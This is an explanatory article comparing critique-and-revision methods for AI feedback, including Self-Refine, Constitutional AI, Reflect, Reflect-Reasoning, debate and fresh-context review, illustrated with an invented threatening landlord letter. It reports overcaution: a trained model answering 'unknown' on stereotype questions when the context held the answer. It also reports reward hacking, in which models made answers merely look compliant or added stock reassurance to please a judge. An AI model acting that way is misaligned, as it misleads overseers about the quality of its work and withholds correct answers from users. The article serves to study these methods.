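# Critique and Revision for AI Feedback: Single-Model, Cross-Model and Debate Versions Compared

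## What critique and revision means and how the versions differ

Critique and revision is a way of improving the output of a language model, an AI system that produces text in reply to a prompt. A model writes an answer, a model comments on what is wrong with it, and a model rewrites the answer using those comments. The comments are a form of AI feedback, which means criticism, scores or preferences about a model's output that come from a model instead of a person. Human feedback is the older method and takes a lot of labour. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) states that training a chat assistant on human judgments typically requires tens of thousands of labelled comparisons. The paper describes an early and influential use of critique and revision at the AI company Anthropic.

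The author is the model that wrote the answer under review. The critic is the model, or the copy of a model, that comments on it. A critic may look for any fault or judge the answer against a clause, which is one written rule. A constitution is the list of clauses.

### From a prompt to a revised answer

Take an invented case. A tenant in the United States has moved out, and the landlord has kept the deposit. The tenant asks a model for a message threatening to report the landlord to the tax office unless the deposit comes back. The model drafts this:

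> Return my $1,400 deposit or I will report your undeclared rent to the IRS. Federal law gives you ten days to pay. I trust that even you can manage that.

The draft has three flaws.

- **Flaw A** is the threat, which may be unlawful. The federal blackmail statute, in the text on govinfo, the US government's publications site, covers anyone who demands money "under a threat of informing" against a violation of federal law. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The wording has no exception for money that the landlord really owes, though whether a court would apply it to a tenant reclaiming a deposit is another matter.
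- **Flaw B** is the ten-day deadline, which the model made up.
- **Flaw C** is the condescending last line.

Anyone who reads the letter can spot flaw C. Catching flaw B requires knowing the law or being able to look it up. A critic that only checks whether the draft followed the request will miss flaw A, because the tenant asked for that threat.

Each step in the process is one call, meaning one prompt to a model and one reply. Write M for the model, x for the request, y for an answer and c for a critique. The basic sequence is then:

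- draft: y₀ = M(x)
- critique: c₀ = M(x, y₀)
- revision: y₁ = M(x, y₀, c₀)

The same model can write the answer, critique it and revise it, with a different instruction for each step. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used roughly this procedure in *Self-Refine*, repeating the critique and revision up to four times. They kept all the earlier answers and critiques in the prompt so that the model could avoid repeating mistakes.

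They also asked for critiques that named the faulty phrase and a concrete change. For the landlord letter, "The ten-day deadline has no source, so delete it or cite the law" would be more useful than "improve the legal accuracy." How much this matters depends on the task. When ChatGPT had to rewrite a text to reverse its sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. When it had to make programs run faster, the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. These were 2023 models, and newer ones may need less guidance.

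Direct revision, the shortest version, leaves out the critique and has a second call check and rewrite the draft in one step. The wording of the second prompt can determine whether this helps. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, the 164 Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark. The first call solved 95.1% of them. When the second prompt told the model to check for errors and always present a final function, the second call repaired 4 programs and broke 51, leaving 66.5% correct. With a prompt that did not force a rewrite, it repaired 2 and broke none. This test favors a cautious prompt, since 156 programs were already right and only 8 needed repair, but plenty of real drafts are mostly right too.

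### Three uses for the result

In the simplest use, the revised letter goes straight to the tenant. The model does not change, so it writes the same flawed first draft for the next tenant with the same request, and the system has to run the critique again.

Developers can also keep the repaired letter as a training example. In supervised fine-tuning, they train an existing model further on prompts paired with the answers it should give, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make those answers more likely. The tenant's request and the repaired letter form one such pair. If developers also keep the flawed draft, they have a preference pair, which is two answers to the same prompt with a label marking the better one.

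The remaining use of the feedback is as a reward signal for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. When the rewards come from a model's judgments, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Bai and colleagues combined the two training uses, first fine-tuning on revised answers and then running reinforcement learning on a model's comparisons between pairs of new answers.

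A mistaken critique does more damage in training than at answering time. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), organises the field by how long feedback lasts. Feedback at answering time affects one episode, while feedback in training affects every later interaction. So a critic that wrongly accepts the ten-day deadline spoils one letter at answering time, but in training it teaches the model that invented deadlines are acceptable.

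Training also tends to discard detail from the feedback. A written critique can explain why the deadline is wrong, while a preference pair records only which letter was better, and a reward is a single number. This allows reward hacking, where the model raises its reward by exploiting errors made by the judge (the model that scores the answers) instead of writing better letters.

### Which model criticises, and what it sees

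The versions of critique and revision differ in which model criticises, what that model sees, how many critiques the system collects, and how many turns the critic and the author exchange.

In self-critique, the model that wrote the answer also critiques it. Cross-model critique uses a different model, in the hope that it will not share the first model's blind spots. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) lists a further source of criticism, tools such as calculators or software tests, whose results do not depend on a model's opinion. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that almost all the new systems it covers now tie the critique to some outside signal of this sort, because a refinement loop is only as good as its feedback. In the landlord letter, a search of housing law could settle flaw B, but no test suite could detect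 that a closing line is condescending.

The critic may see only the answer, or also the request, the clauses, other critics' comments or the whole conversation in which the author wrote the answer. In fresh-context critique, a model critiques its own answer in a new conversation, without seeing the one in which it wrote the answer.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) treats whether the critic shares the original conversation and whether it sees the request as separate settings. A critic that sees the tenant's request may excuse the threat because the tenant wanted it. A critic that sees only the letter can't use that excuse, but it also can't tell if the letter leaves out something the tenant asked for. It is easy to change both settings at once by accident. In Song's data, the reviewer in the original conversation had the request and the main fresh-context reviewer did not, so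 we can't tell which change produced a difference between their scores.

### How many critiques, and how many turns

A critic that misses a flaw on one attempt may catch it on another, so some systems collect several critiques and combine them into one verdict or one list of flaws, a step called aggregation. Extra critiques can catch more flaws but also add wrong complaints, and researchers measure this tradeoff with precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of a critic's complaints that point to real flaws, and recall is the share of the real flaws that the critic found. F1 combines the two as twice their product divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high.

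If a critic makes four complaints about the landlord letter and two match flaws A and C, its precision is 2/4, or 50%, its recall is 2/3, or 67%, and its F1 is 57%. Precision matters because a critic could get perfect recall by objecting to every word, which would not be useful.

Computing any of these measures requires knowing the real flaws, and a common solution is to plant them. Song's experiment used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with five planted errors in each, and a program matched the reviewers' complaints against the list. A complaint about a real defect that nobody had planted counted as a false alarm, so the precision figures are probably too low. Song also averaged each measure over many reviews, so the average F1 can differ from the F1 calculated from average precision and recall. Fresh-context reviews averaged 31.5% precision, 27.1% recall and 28.6% F1, while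 the formula gives 29.1% from the first two averages. Such small mismatches are normal in published tables and don't imply an arithmetic mistake.

The last choice is the number of turns. A single-turn critique is one critique followed by one revision, and the author never replies. In a critic-author dialogue, the critic comments, the author replies or revises, and the critic comments again. Huang and Zhou warn that without a stopping rule, such as a fixed number of rounds or a quality threshold, the dialogue can over-edit the answer or swing back and forth between versions.

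In multi-agent debate, each participant acts as both author and critic instead of keeping a fixed role. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model answer the question independently. Each copy then reads the others' answers and writes an updated answer, and the exchange can repeat for more rounds. This differs from debate training, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards author and critic for persuading a judge.

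### What each version costs

A call budget is the number of calls or tokens that a version uses for one answer. Tokens are the short chunks of text that models read and write, and providers usually charge by them. The table counts calls, assuming four critiques (k = 4), three debating agents (N = 3) and three rounds (T = 3). Calls that do not depend on each other can run at the same time, so the last column gives the number that must run one after another, which affects how long a user waits.

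| Version | Calls it makes | Formula | Worked example | Calls in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct revision | draft, rewrite | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Single-turn critique | draft, critique, revision | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| k critiques with a merging step | draft, k critiques, merge, revision | k + 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Critic-author dialogue of T rounds | draft, then a critique and a revision per round | 1 + 2T | 7 | 7 |
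| Debate of N agents over T rounds | N answers per round | N × T | 9 | 3 |

Real systems can depart from these counts. Handing all four critiques straight to the author saves the merging call. A dialogue that stops because the critic has no more complaints takes one call beyond its completed rounds, for the final critique. Papers on debate count rounds differently. Du and colleagues count the independent opening answers as round 1, as the table does, but *Self-signals Driven Multi-LLM Debate for Efficient and Accurate Reasoning* (2025) labels them round 0, so a "three-round" debate takes 12 calls instead of 9. The table also assumes that the debate ends in a vote, which works for numbers and multiple-choice answers. A majority vote doesn't work for three differently worded letters to a landlord, so that case needs a tenth call, in which a judge picks one or merges them.

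The number of calls is a rough guide to cost. In Prajapati and Mohite's experiment, the second call averaged 807 tokens on the Python problems, where the model rewrote whole functions, and 39 on school mathematics, where it mostly confirmed its answer. Debate uses more tokens than its number of calls suggests because every agent has to read the others' answers. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (2025) gives the total for N agents over T rounds as N × (Q + R(N − 1)(T − 1) + RT) tokens, where Q is the length of the opening prompt, R is the average length of an answer, and the middle term counts the tokens each agent reads from the others. With Q = 100 and R = 200, three agents over three rounds use 4,500 tokens. Six agents use 16,200, which is 3.6 times as many tokens for twice as many calls.

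*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured the same effect by comparing debate with isolated revision, in which each copy of a model revises its own answer without seeing the others'. Both methods ran ten copies for three rounds, or 30 calls. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-7B used 18,240 tokens per problem in debate and 5,396 in isolated revision. The copies wrote about 2,400 of those tokens either way, so nearly all of the difference came from reading. Across three models and two benchmarks, debate used from a little over twice to 3.4 times as many tokens as isolated revision.

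## One model criticises its own answer against written clauses

Self-critique avoids the extra reading that debate requires, but its designers must still decide what standard the critic applies and whether to rewrite the answer after every critique. The best-known early system picked one clause at random and always rewrote the answer. Newer systems show the critic the whole list of clauses and leave good drafts unchanged.

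### Self-Refine, the general loop

This procedure is a specific form of Self-Refine, the repeated critique and revision by one model described in the first section. Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks, from dialogue to mathematical reasoning, with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The refined outputs scored higher than the same models' one-step outputs with human raters and on automatic metrics, by about 20 percentage points on average. Refinement took several model calls instead of one, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation rather than the criticism.

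A critic without a written standard judges by whatever its training taught it to value. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, encountered this problem when they used Self-Refine with a list of unusual clauses. The feedback sometimes ignored the list and focused on general helpfulness or harmlessness. To make the loop work as intended, they had to write the clauses into the feedback, scoring and revision prompts and change the examples.

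### How Constitutional AI made its training data

Bai and colleagues used a loop of this kind with written clauses in 2022, before Self-Refine appeared. They wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They started from a model trained with human feedback to be helpful but not harmless, so it would comply with most harmful requests.

1. **Draft.** The model answers a red-team prompt, meaning one designed to provoke a harmful answer. In the paper's example, someone wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app for it.
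2. **Critique request.** The system adds a fixed instruction to the same conversation, based on one clause. Here it asks the model to point out anything harmful or illegal in its last reply.
3. **Critique.** The model writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
4. **Revision request.** The system adds the instruction that goes with the same clause, which is to rewrite the reply without the harmful content.
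5. **Revision.** The model now advises against hacking the wifi and warns of legal trouble.
6. **Repeat.** The system attaches the revised reply to the original prompt, as if it had been the first answer, and returns to step 2 with another randomly drawn clause.
7. **Fine-tune.** After four rounds, the prompts and revised replies become training examples.

Each clause in this system is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 such pairs, many with similar meanings, and describe the selection as fairly ad hoc.

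The run used 182,831 red-team prompts, of which people wrote 42,496 and a model generated the rest. Each prompt needed one draft, four critiques and four revisions, so the run produced 731,324 revised answers and took about 1.65 million model calls. The model sampled at temperature 1, which means it drew each word according to its own probabilities and so gave varied answers.

The model sometimes wrote a critique when the prompt asked for a revision, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues dealt with this by adding few-shot examples (worked samples inside the prompt), all in the same format.

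In the last step, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant, rather than the model that had written the revisions. They trained it on the revisions from all four rounds and, to keep it useful, on two ordinary answers to each of 135,296 harmless requests. Crowdworkers found the result more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less helpful than either. The supervised stage mainly gave the reinforcement learning that followed a better starting point.

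### What the ablations found

Bai and colleagues ran three ablations on the supervised stage, removing or varying one part at a time to see what it contributed. They rated the answers with preference models, which are trained on human comparisons to give any answer a numerical score.

Adding clauses did not raise the harmlessness score. A longer list was expected to produce more varied answers, which would help the later training, but this was not measured.

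Each revision raised the harmlessness score and lowered the helpfulness score, while a score combining the two kept rising. Bai and colleagues warn that preference models become less reliable at high scores. When they read the answers themselves, they found that the first revision had usually removed most of the harm, but it was harder to tell whether later revisions helped.

In one of their printed samples, the final answer depends partly on the order in which the clauses came up. Asked how to steal from a grocery store, the model condemns theft and suggests food banks in its first revision. In the second critique, it calls this reply perfect but rewrites it anyway. In the third, it says the reply should point out that theft is illegal, although the reply already did. In the fourth, it objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, and it removes that talk in the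 last revision.

The third ablation compared critiquing before revising with revising directly, which would have cut the calls per prompt from nine to five. Critiques gave smaller models clearly better harmlessness scores but gave large models almost no advantage. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, wrote critiques that were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated.

The wording of the clauses probably contributed to that. About half of the 16 critique requests assume the reply has a fault, and several ask for the strongest possible case against it. No request lets the model stop if it finds nothing wrong.

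Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. I find this argument weaker than the measurements, since a revision that improves the answer after a mistaken critique can't have depended much on the critique's content.

### From critiques to pairwise labels

In the second stage of Constitutional AI, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each red-team prompt. A separate feedback model then read the conversation, both answers and one clause from a second set of 16. Its probabilities for choosing A or B became the label, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. The basic version of this stage has no written critique.

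Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on both these labels and human comparisons of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. They report that the resulting model was significantly more harmless than the supervised version and the models trained on human feedback. They also found that averaging over many clauses made the preference model more robust.

Too much of this training led to reward hacking, in which the model became overly harsh or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to red-team prompts. Rewriting some clauses to discourage preachy or accusatory answers seemed to help, though this judgment came from reading samples, not from measurement.

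### The method since 2022

Developers still use constitutions. Anthropic published one for its Claude models in January 2026, and *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the approaches that fix the principles before training. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the Swiss AI Initiative aligned its Apertus model with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values. A published list of principles doesn't reveal how a developer trains on it, so neither case shows that a laboratory still runs the 2022 loop, which picks clauses at random and always requires a rewrite.

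Smaller research projects have continued to use the critique-and-revision loop. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) repeats both stages with Llama 3-8B, again with clauses drawn at random. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) applies one critique and one rewrite to four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and its critic checks a set of rules instead of a single clause. The researchers first suppressed the models' tendency to refuse by removing one direction from their internal activations, because the models' existing safety training could have hidden the effect of the critique. Anyone who tests the method on a recent chat model faces the same difficulty.

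### One clause or the whole list

The landlord letter shows why the choice matters. Its three flaws are the threat to report the landlord to the tax office (A), the invented ten-day deadline (B) and the condescending last line (C).

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) contains a recent set of one-clause prompts. The critic receives one principle and the answer, and returns its reasons with a short list of required changes. A second prompt gives the reviser the request, the answer and the critique, and tells it to act on that critique alone. A prompt of this kind for the letter might read:

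> Principle: the answer must not help anyone make an unlawful threat. Quote each passage of the letter that conflicts with this principle and propose a specific change. Ignore other problems. If nothing conflicts, reply "none".

If the model does this correctly, the revision is:

> Return my $1,400 deposit. Federal law gives you ten days to pay. I trust that even you can manage that.

Flaw A has gone, and B and C remain because the prompt put them out of bounds. A version with the whole list might read:

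> Principles:
>
> 1. Do not help anyone make an unlawful threat.
> 2. State a law, deadline or figure only with its source.
> 3. Be polite to everyone, including the person who will receive the message.
> 4. Do what the user asked, except where principles 1 to 3 forbid it.
>
> For each principle, say in one line whether the letter follows it, and quote the passage that shows this. Then write KEEP if no problem is worth a rewrite, or REVISE if at least one is. Judge the letter, not the request.

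A correct run answers REVISE and names all three flaws. The rewrite could then be:

> Please return my $1,400 deposit. If you do not, I intend to file a claim in small claims court.

If the second principle said "state only true facts", the critic would need to know that no such federal deadline exists, and the model that invented the deadline may well accept it on review (the self-correction blind spot). The principle instead asks for a source, and the critic can see that the letter cites none even if it doesn't know the law. The model could still invent a source in the next draft.

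The table compares the flaws each prompt can cover. The percentages in the last row are the chance that at least one of four random draws picks a clause naming that kind of flaw.

| What the critic checks | A: threat | B: invented deadline | C: condescending line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful threats only | yes | no | no |
| Sources only | no | yes, as unsourced | no |
| Politeness only | no | no | yes |
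| All four principles | yes | yes, as unsourced | yes |
| Four random draws from the 16 clauses of Bai and colleagues | 85% | 0% | 68% |

By my count, six of those 16 clauses mention illegal or criminal conduct, and the chance of missing all six in four independent draws is (10/16)⁴, or 15%. Four clauses mention insensitive, offensive, derogatory or unsympathetic language, and the chance of missing all four is (12/16)⁴, or 32%. None of the 16 mentions false statements. These figures are rough because a critic could interpret a general word like "harmful" to cover any of the flaws.

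Drawing clauses at random makes more sense in training than at answering time. Over 731,324 revisions, each of the 16 clauses came up about 45,700 times, so training covered all of them many times. A tenant who needs one letter has it checked only against the clauses that happen to be drawn. The safe alternatives are to make a separate critique call for each clause or to check the whole list in one call.

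### Reflect: score every clause, then decide

Reflect, which Bell and colleagues published in January 2026, works entirely through prompts, with no training. The model first writes a draft with all the clauses in its prompt. In a second call, it scores the draft on each clause from 1 to 5. If every score is 3 or higher, the user gets the draft. Otherwise, the model critiques the weak points and revises the answer in a single third call.

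In the main experiment, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Mistral-7B answered 500 prompts from each of two red-team collections, one paired with 12 clauses and the other with 10. The clauses were chosen because the models had not trained on them. Examples include "use gentle humor where culturally appropriate" and a requirement to mention major events in US history. GPT-4.1 then scored each answer on each clause, and a 1 or 2 counted as a violation.

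With the clauses in the prompt but no review, Claude Haiku 3.5 violated 47.3% of the clauses in the first collection. Reflect cut this to 13.3%. It also cut GPT-4.1-mini's rate from 7.7% to 3.5% and Mistral-7B's from 4.0% to 2.9%. In the second collection, the rate fell from 16.9% to 6.0% for Claude Haiku 3.5, from 10.4% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 13.8% to 7.7% for Mistral-7B.

In the first collection, GPT-4.1-mini's violations fell by more than half, but its average score rose only from 4.55 to 4.65. Review mostly repairs the worst answers, which has little effect on the average. The gain was larger for weaker models, as it had been for critiques in 2022. On the 5-point scale, GPT-4.1-nano gained 0.51 and the full GPT-4.1 only 0.07, though the full model started at 4.85 and had little room to improve.

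These figures depend on the judge. Bell and colleagues asked 50 people to score some of the same answers. The judge agreed with people on whether an answer violated a clause 89% of the time for one list and 81% for the other, slightly more often than people agreed with each other. But Bell and colleagues suspect that the judge favours answers that openly tick off each clause, and rewriting an answer to fit a list of clauses tends to produce such answers.

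Reflect can save tokens because it does not always revise. The next table compares its token use on GPT-4.1-mini with that of the adapted version of Self-Refine. The HHH list has only three clauses (honest, helpful and harmless), and the model already follows them well.

| Method | Tokens, 12 unusual clauses | Violations | Tokens, HHH list | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses in the prompt, no review | 742 | 7.7% | 159 | 0.27% |
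| Reflect | 3,717 | 3.5% | 591 | 0.20% |
| Self-Refine, one round | 7,277 | 1.8% | 4,502 | 0.60% |
| Self-Refine, until it stops | 20,744 | 1.4% | 9,267 | 0.53% |

Bell and colleagues call the violation rates comparable. I don't think that is right for the unusual clauses, where one round of Self-Refine left about half as many violations as Reflect but used about twice as many tokens. The extra tokens may be worthwhile if violations have serious consequences.

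On the HHH list, the adapted Self-Refine did worse than no review. However, if that test also used 500 prompts, the four rates correspond to 4, 3, 9 and 8 violations out of 1,500 scores. These counts are too small to prove that the extra rewriting did harm, but they give no reason to use it either.

Some of the printed examples show more directly how revision can make an answer worse. A student asks Claude Haiku 3.5 for ways to take notes in lectures, and the draft explains how to lay out a page by the Cornell method. The model gives itself a 2 for the clause on local resources, so it rewrites the answer around campus workshops and tutoring centres and drops most of the explanation of the Cornell method. In another case, GPT-4.1-mini gives its answer on online harassment a low score for humour and adds a joke about a dinner guest who juggles knives. Both revisions follow the flagged clause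 better, but I prefer the drafts.

A longer list of clauses makes unnecessary rewrites more likely. If a single low score triggers a rewrite, and the critic wrongly fails a good answer on each clause 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of an unnecessary rewrite is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n clauses. That is 14% for three clauses and 46% for twelve. Real mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, which would lower the figure for twelve. Even so, Bell and colleagues report that Reflect's self-evaluation tends to find violations where their judge sees none.

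Reflect's revisions can also serve as training data, as in Constitutional AI. Supervised fine-tuning on 1,664 revised answers raised GPT-4.1-mini's average score on the 12 clauses from 1.68 to 4.60, with no clauses in the prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, reached only 1.70.

However, the full Reflect procedure could give worse answers with the fine-tuned models than with the ordinary model. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning taught the models to make answers look compliant, for instance by naming the clauses. Such an answer passes the self-check even when it doesn't follow the clause, so the model never critiques it. If this explanation is right, a team that trains a model on the model's own revisions should check that the critic still catches planted violations after training.

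### Reflect-Reasoning: train the model to review itself

Reflect is limited by how well the model criticises when prompted. In November 2026, Bell and colleagues tried to improve the critic by training it. Their Reflect-Reasoning model receives the list of clauses in its system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. In a single call, it writes a draft, briefly compares the draft with the clauses, and outputs KEEP or REVISE. After REVISE, it also writes a critique and a new answer. This format replaces Reflect's numerical scores, which the authors found hard to calibrate.

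They trained five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, in two phases. The first phase taught the models the format. Each model wrote drafts under 8 to 15 clauses from a pool of 125, and the larger GPT-4.1 wrote the decisions, critiques and revisions. They set the mix of examples at two thirds REVISE and one third KEEP.

The second phase was reinforcement learning. A judge model compared the draft with one from the untrained model to stop the drafts from getting worse. It also compared the revision with the draft and ranked several attempts at the same prompt. A smaller part of the reward discouraged long outputs.

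The main test used 16 clauses that the models had not seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 judged which of two answers followed the clauses better, and a tie counted as half a win. The trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with the untrained models that had the clauses in their system prompt. They won 66.8% to 86.9% against explicit prompting, a version of Reflect that uses the same KEEP or REVISE decision without the training.

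Some of that second advantage comes from revising more often. The table's second column of figures covers only the prompts where both versions chose REVISE.

| Model | Win rate against explicit prompting | Win rate when both revise | How often the trained model revises | How often the prompted model revises | Growth in answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 66.8% | 55.0% | 96.9% | 46.5% | 63% |
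| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.5% | 58.6% | not reported | not reported | 134% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 82.2% | 64.6% | 100% | 21.0% | 163% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.0% | 76.9% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 41% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 86.9% | 82.9% | 91.2% | 62.8% | 64% |

The prompted Qwen kept four drafts out of five, so most of its losses came from unrevised drafts. Its opponent's advantage shrinks by 18 points when both revise. Mistral already revised nearly everything when prompted, and its win rate doesn't change. For the two Olmo models, the result when both revise is close enough to 50% that it could be chance. Training improved the critiques of Mistral and Tulu, but for the other three models much of the gain seems to come from choosing REVISE.

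After training, the model almost never chooses KEEP. Some of the prompts were adversarial, so many drafts did need revision, but on the same prompts the prompted versions kept an average of 43% of their drafts.

The reward probably explains this. A revision scores 1 if it beats the draft, 0 if it ties and −0.3 if it loses, while KEEP scores 0. A model whose revisions win 30% of the time and lose 70% therefore averages 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09, more than it would get from KEEP. There is also a bonus when the draft and the revision both win. The length penalty pushes the other way, but it has half the weight. A larger penalty for losing revisions and more prompts whose drafts are already good could make KEEP more meaningful.

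### How far to trust the win rates

Bell and colleagues checked their judge against 162 people, each of whom compared five pairs of answers. Overall, the majority of raters preferred Reflect-Reasoning in 85% of pairs, and the judge preferred it in 91%. In the easy comparison, where the opponent only had clauses in its system prompt, the judge matched the human majority in 90% to 100% of pairs.

When the comparison was with explicit prompting, the judge matched the majority much less often, in 61% of pairs for the unseen general clauses, 56% for a set of medical clauses and 47% for a financial set. People also agreed with one another less on these pairs.

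On the general clauses, Reflect-Reasoning had a win rate of 70% in individual human ratings and 84% from the judge on the same pairs. For finance, the judge gave it 85% and the human ratings gave it 57%, with a margin of 10 points, so the human result could be a tie. I read the published figures of 66.8% to 86.9% as evidence of a real improvement over prompting, but I think they overstate its size.

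The results for law are the least reliable. The trained Qwen won 47.3% of comparisons against explicit prompting with 53 clauses from lawyers' rules of conduct, and 12.0% with 12 of those clauses. The paper reports doubts about whether its judge worked in this domain and leaves these results out of its main findings, although the people surveyed preferred Reflect-Reasoning there too.

They also trained a version of Constitutional AI on Olmo-3-7B as a baseline. Reflect-Reasoning beat it in about 77% of comparisons on the general clauses, whether or not the baseline had the clauses in its prompt. The baseline was simpler than the original, with one round of critique instead of four and DPO in place of a preference model and reinforcement learning. The test also measured obedience to new clauses, while Constitutional AI only teaches the ones it trained on. The result therefore shows an advantage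 in adapting to a new list, but not which method would be better at enforcing a fixed list, which was the original's goal.

The training does not strictly need a stronger judge. When the untrained Tulu model was the judge in the second phase, the trained model won 79.7% of comparisons with explicit prompting. The figure was 86.9% with the usual judge and 64.4% after the first phase alone. GPT-4.1 wrote the first-phase examples in all three cases, so even the version judged by Tulu learned from a larger model.

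### Tokens and answer length

On average, a plain answer with the clauses in the system prompt took 961 input and output tokens combined, Reflect-Reasoning took 2,148 and explicit prompting took 3,487. Explicit prompting used more input tokens than Reflect-Reasoning (2,682 against 724) because it sends the clauses and the draft back to the model with every call, but it used fewer output tokens (805 against 1,424).

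Reflect-Reasoning uses fewer tokens per answer than explicit prompting, but more written ones (724 read and 1,424 written, against 2,682 read and 805 written). Providers usually charge more for written tokens, so Reflect-Reasoning is cheaper only if a written token costs less than about 3.2 times as much as a token read. At a ratio of 5, it costs about 17% more per answer.

The answers shown to the user also became longer, averaging 549 tokens against 273 with explicit prompting. Qwen's grew from 493 to 1,299. Some of the added length is useful, because Reflect-Reasoning models more often explain a refusal and suggest an alternative, as the revised landlord letter does with small claims court. But judges may prefer longer answers for their length alone, so a further comparison used only pairs in which both versions revised and the trained model's answer was the same length as the other or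 shorter. Tulu still won 76% of these pairs and Mistral 73%, while Olmo-3-7B won 45%. The two larger models produced too few such pairs to test.

Another side effect appeared on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In half of them the text doesn't say who did what, so the right answer is "unknown", and in the other half it does. The models were given clauses against stereotyping, including one that told them to answer from the context. When the text contained the answer, the untrained model was right 48.8% of the time and the Reflect-Reasoning model 5.4%. The trained model mostly answered "unknown", so it followed the clause about missing information and neglected the one about using the context.

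Bell and colleagues acknowledge that Reflect-Reasoning has no explicit way to rank one clause above another. Until it does, the clauses' wording has to express the ranking, as in the fourth landlord principle, and a test set should include cases where the cautious answer is wrong.

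## Reviewing in the same conversation or a fresh one

Reflect-Reasoning drafts, judges and rewrites within a single reply, so the critic sees the draft as its own earlier words. The same model could also receive the draft in a new conversation, as if a user had pasted it in. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the two reviews differ only in the text the model receives and the labels on that text, but these differences can be enough to change the verdict.

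### How the layouts differ

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role label. The system label marks the developer's standing instructions, the user label marks what the person wrote, and the assistant label marks the model's own replies. Many models also have a tool label for the output of a search or a calculator. The table shows how the landlord letter could reach the critic.

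| Layout | What the critic receives, in order | Label on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Same reply | One request to write the letter and then review it | assistant |
| Follow-up in the writing conversation | The tenant's request, the letter, then a request to review it | assistant |
| New conversation with the request | One message with the tenant's request, the letter and the review instructions | user |
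| New conversation with the answer alone | One message with the letter and the review instructions | user |

In the third layout, the single message might read:

> A tenant asked for a message threatening to report the landlord to the tax office unless they return the deposit. Quote each flawed passage in the draft below, explain the flaw and propose a change. If you find no flaws, reply "none".
>
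> Draft: Return my $1,400 deposit or I will report your undeclared rent to the IRS. Federal law gives you ten days to pay. I trust that even you can manage that.

For the last layout, the developer deletes the first sentence.

Reviewing the letter in a new conversation changes how it is labelled and removes everything the model and the user wrote while producing it, including the original request unless the developer copies it across. The input is also shorter: Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, puts a typical working conversation at more than 50,000 tokens and a fresh review at about 5,000. A follow-up question in the original conversation can still need little new computation, because the system may be able to reuse the work it has already done on the earlier messages.

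### Early tests of self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to review their previous answers and answer again, without telling them whether the first answer was right. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense multiple-choice questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in these questions often look plausible, and asking the model to reconsider can push it towards one of them.

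On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The drop in accuracy depended on the wording of the review request. Llama-2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt asked for "any serious problems", but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. With the second wording, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in the sample of 200.

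Huang and colleagues also explained why earlier papers had reported gains. Some had used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so they never revised a right answer. With this method, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. In Self-Refine's task of writing a text that includes a list of given concepts, the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. With a better first prompt, the initial answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

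The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi et al., 2024) found no earlier work showing that prompting alone makes self-correction succeed on general tasks. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, or on a few unusually suitable tasks. By contrast, the benchmark *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains even without outside information, though the gains were steadier with it.

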